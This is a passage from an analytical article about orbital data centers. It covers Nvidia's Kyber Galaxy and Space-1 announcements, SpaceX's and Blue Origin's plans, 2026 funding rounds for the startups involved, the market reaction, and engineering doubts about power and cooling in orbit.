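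Blue Origin, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos's rocket company, has been more secretive. Bisnow says the company had reportedly worked on orbital data centers for more than a year before its plans became public in late 2025. According to IBM, Amazon petitioned the FCC to deny SpaceX's application for a million satellites, but the agency partially approved it in November.

SpaceX is both Nvidia's most important space customer and a possible competitor. In March, Musk announced TeraFab, a $20 billion to $25 billion factory that would make radiation-hardened chips for orbital data centers, according to Altman Solon's *Data Centers in Space* (2026). Five months later, SpaceX chose Nvidia's chips for its first Starmind satellite. A new chip factory takes years to build, so SpaceX may be using Nvidia's chips until it has its own. TechTarget says SpaceX's long-term goal is 100 gigawatts of computing in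 orbit, or about half a million satellites, each with the power of one rack on the ground. Without SpaceX, Nvidia's potential space business would be much smaller.

Established makers of radiation-hardened chips have a smaller but more secure market. Axiom Space had chosen a Microchip processor for its next computer on the space station before Nvidia announced Space-1. Customers choose such chips for their reliability, and neither Space-1 nor Kyber Galaxy is a substitute for them.

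OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called orbital data centers "ridiculous", at least under current conditions, IBM reports. His opinion matters more than most because OpenAI is one of the biggest users of Nvidia's GPUs, though he also competes with Musk.

### Money for the startups

Private investors were more enthusiastic. Three of the six companies raised a total of $1.125 billion between March and November 2026.

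| Company | Month | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starcloud | March | $170 million | $1.1 billion |
| Cowboy Space (formerly Aetherflux) | May | $275 million | $2 billion |
| Starcloud | August | $250 million | $2.3 billion |
| Kepler | November | $430 million | – |

That is slightly less than Nvidia's average daily revenue. The total also overstates the funding for orbital data centers, because much of Kepler's money will pay for a military sensing network. Without Kepler, the total is $695 million, enough to buy about nine Falcon 9 launches with nothing left for satellites.

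Starcloud's valuation more than doubled in five months, although it launched nothing in that time and its second satellite was delayed from October 2026 to 2027. Investors seem to be paying for the chance that it will become a very large business. Nvidia joined the August round, reportedly investing $25 million, which is about half an hour of its revenue. This is a weaker endorsement than an outsider's investment would be, because Starcloud will probably spend some of its money on Nvidia's chips.

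Sophia Space had closed its $10 million seed round before the announcement. Its $300 million September agreement with SLI is a framework for leasing satellites, so it does not belong in the total.

### The response to Kyber Galaxy

Nvidia's shares rose 2.7% on December 1, the day it announced Kyber Galaxy. The Nasdaq 100 rose 1.7%, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Gains 2.8% as U.S. Stocks Extend Rally* (2026), and dpa-AFX's *Aktien New York Schluss* (2026) describes a broader recovery in technology shares.

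Investors had more pressing news about Nvidia that day. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reported that Huang had stepped down as chief executive before the company's November results. Nvidia had since reinstated him, and he missed the Washington conference because House members were questioning him in private. The finance chief, Colette Kress, repeated a forecast that revenue would grow by about 75% in the next fiscal year. Zheng reports that Nvidia also announced a partnership with the chipmaker Cerebras.

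The plan to put Vera Rubin on a SpaceX satellite had also been public since at least August, when Open Magazine's *SpaceX-Nvidia Orbital AI Supercomputer* discussed it, so investors had had more than three months to take it into account.

Tangermann (2026), in *Nvidia Would Rather Blast Its GPUs Into Space*, suspects that Nvidia timed the announcement to distract investors, whose shares had lost about 30% in six months. But the conference took place on schedule, and Nvidia had been designing the system with SpaceX since at least August, so it was an obvious thing to present there. Tangermann also doubts that anyone knows whether the system will work or make financial sense, and cites a paper on how launching a million satellites could damage the ozone layer.

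Engineers had raised many of the same objections before December. An IEEE Spectrum article excerpted in Slashdot's *The Space-Based Data Center Hype Machine Is Already In Orbit* points out that only about 14,500 active satellites are in orbit, about two-thirds of them SpaceX's Starlink satellites. A million satellites would be 69 times as many. The article also lists cooling, ionizing radiation, maintenance and debris as unsolved problems. GeekRadar makes the narrower point that shrinking Kyber Galaxy's computer does not reduce its need for radiators, solar power and data links, which will determine how much it can do.

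Buck was much more confident on stage. He said that radiating heat away works especially well in space, and that a Vera Rubin rack needs about three tennis courts of solar panels. That is about 780 square meters, compared with 1,100 to 1,300 in Turyshev's model. Buck's figure is possible, because panels of that size would have to convert only 18 to 21% of the sunlight to power the rack, and the best space cells convert more. But it leaves less margin than Turyshev's for aging cells and the satellite's other power needs. Buck also acknowledged that Nvidia was still working on how to bring its full computing capability to orbit.
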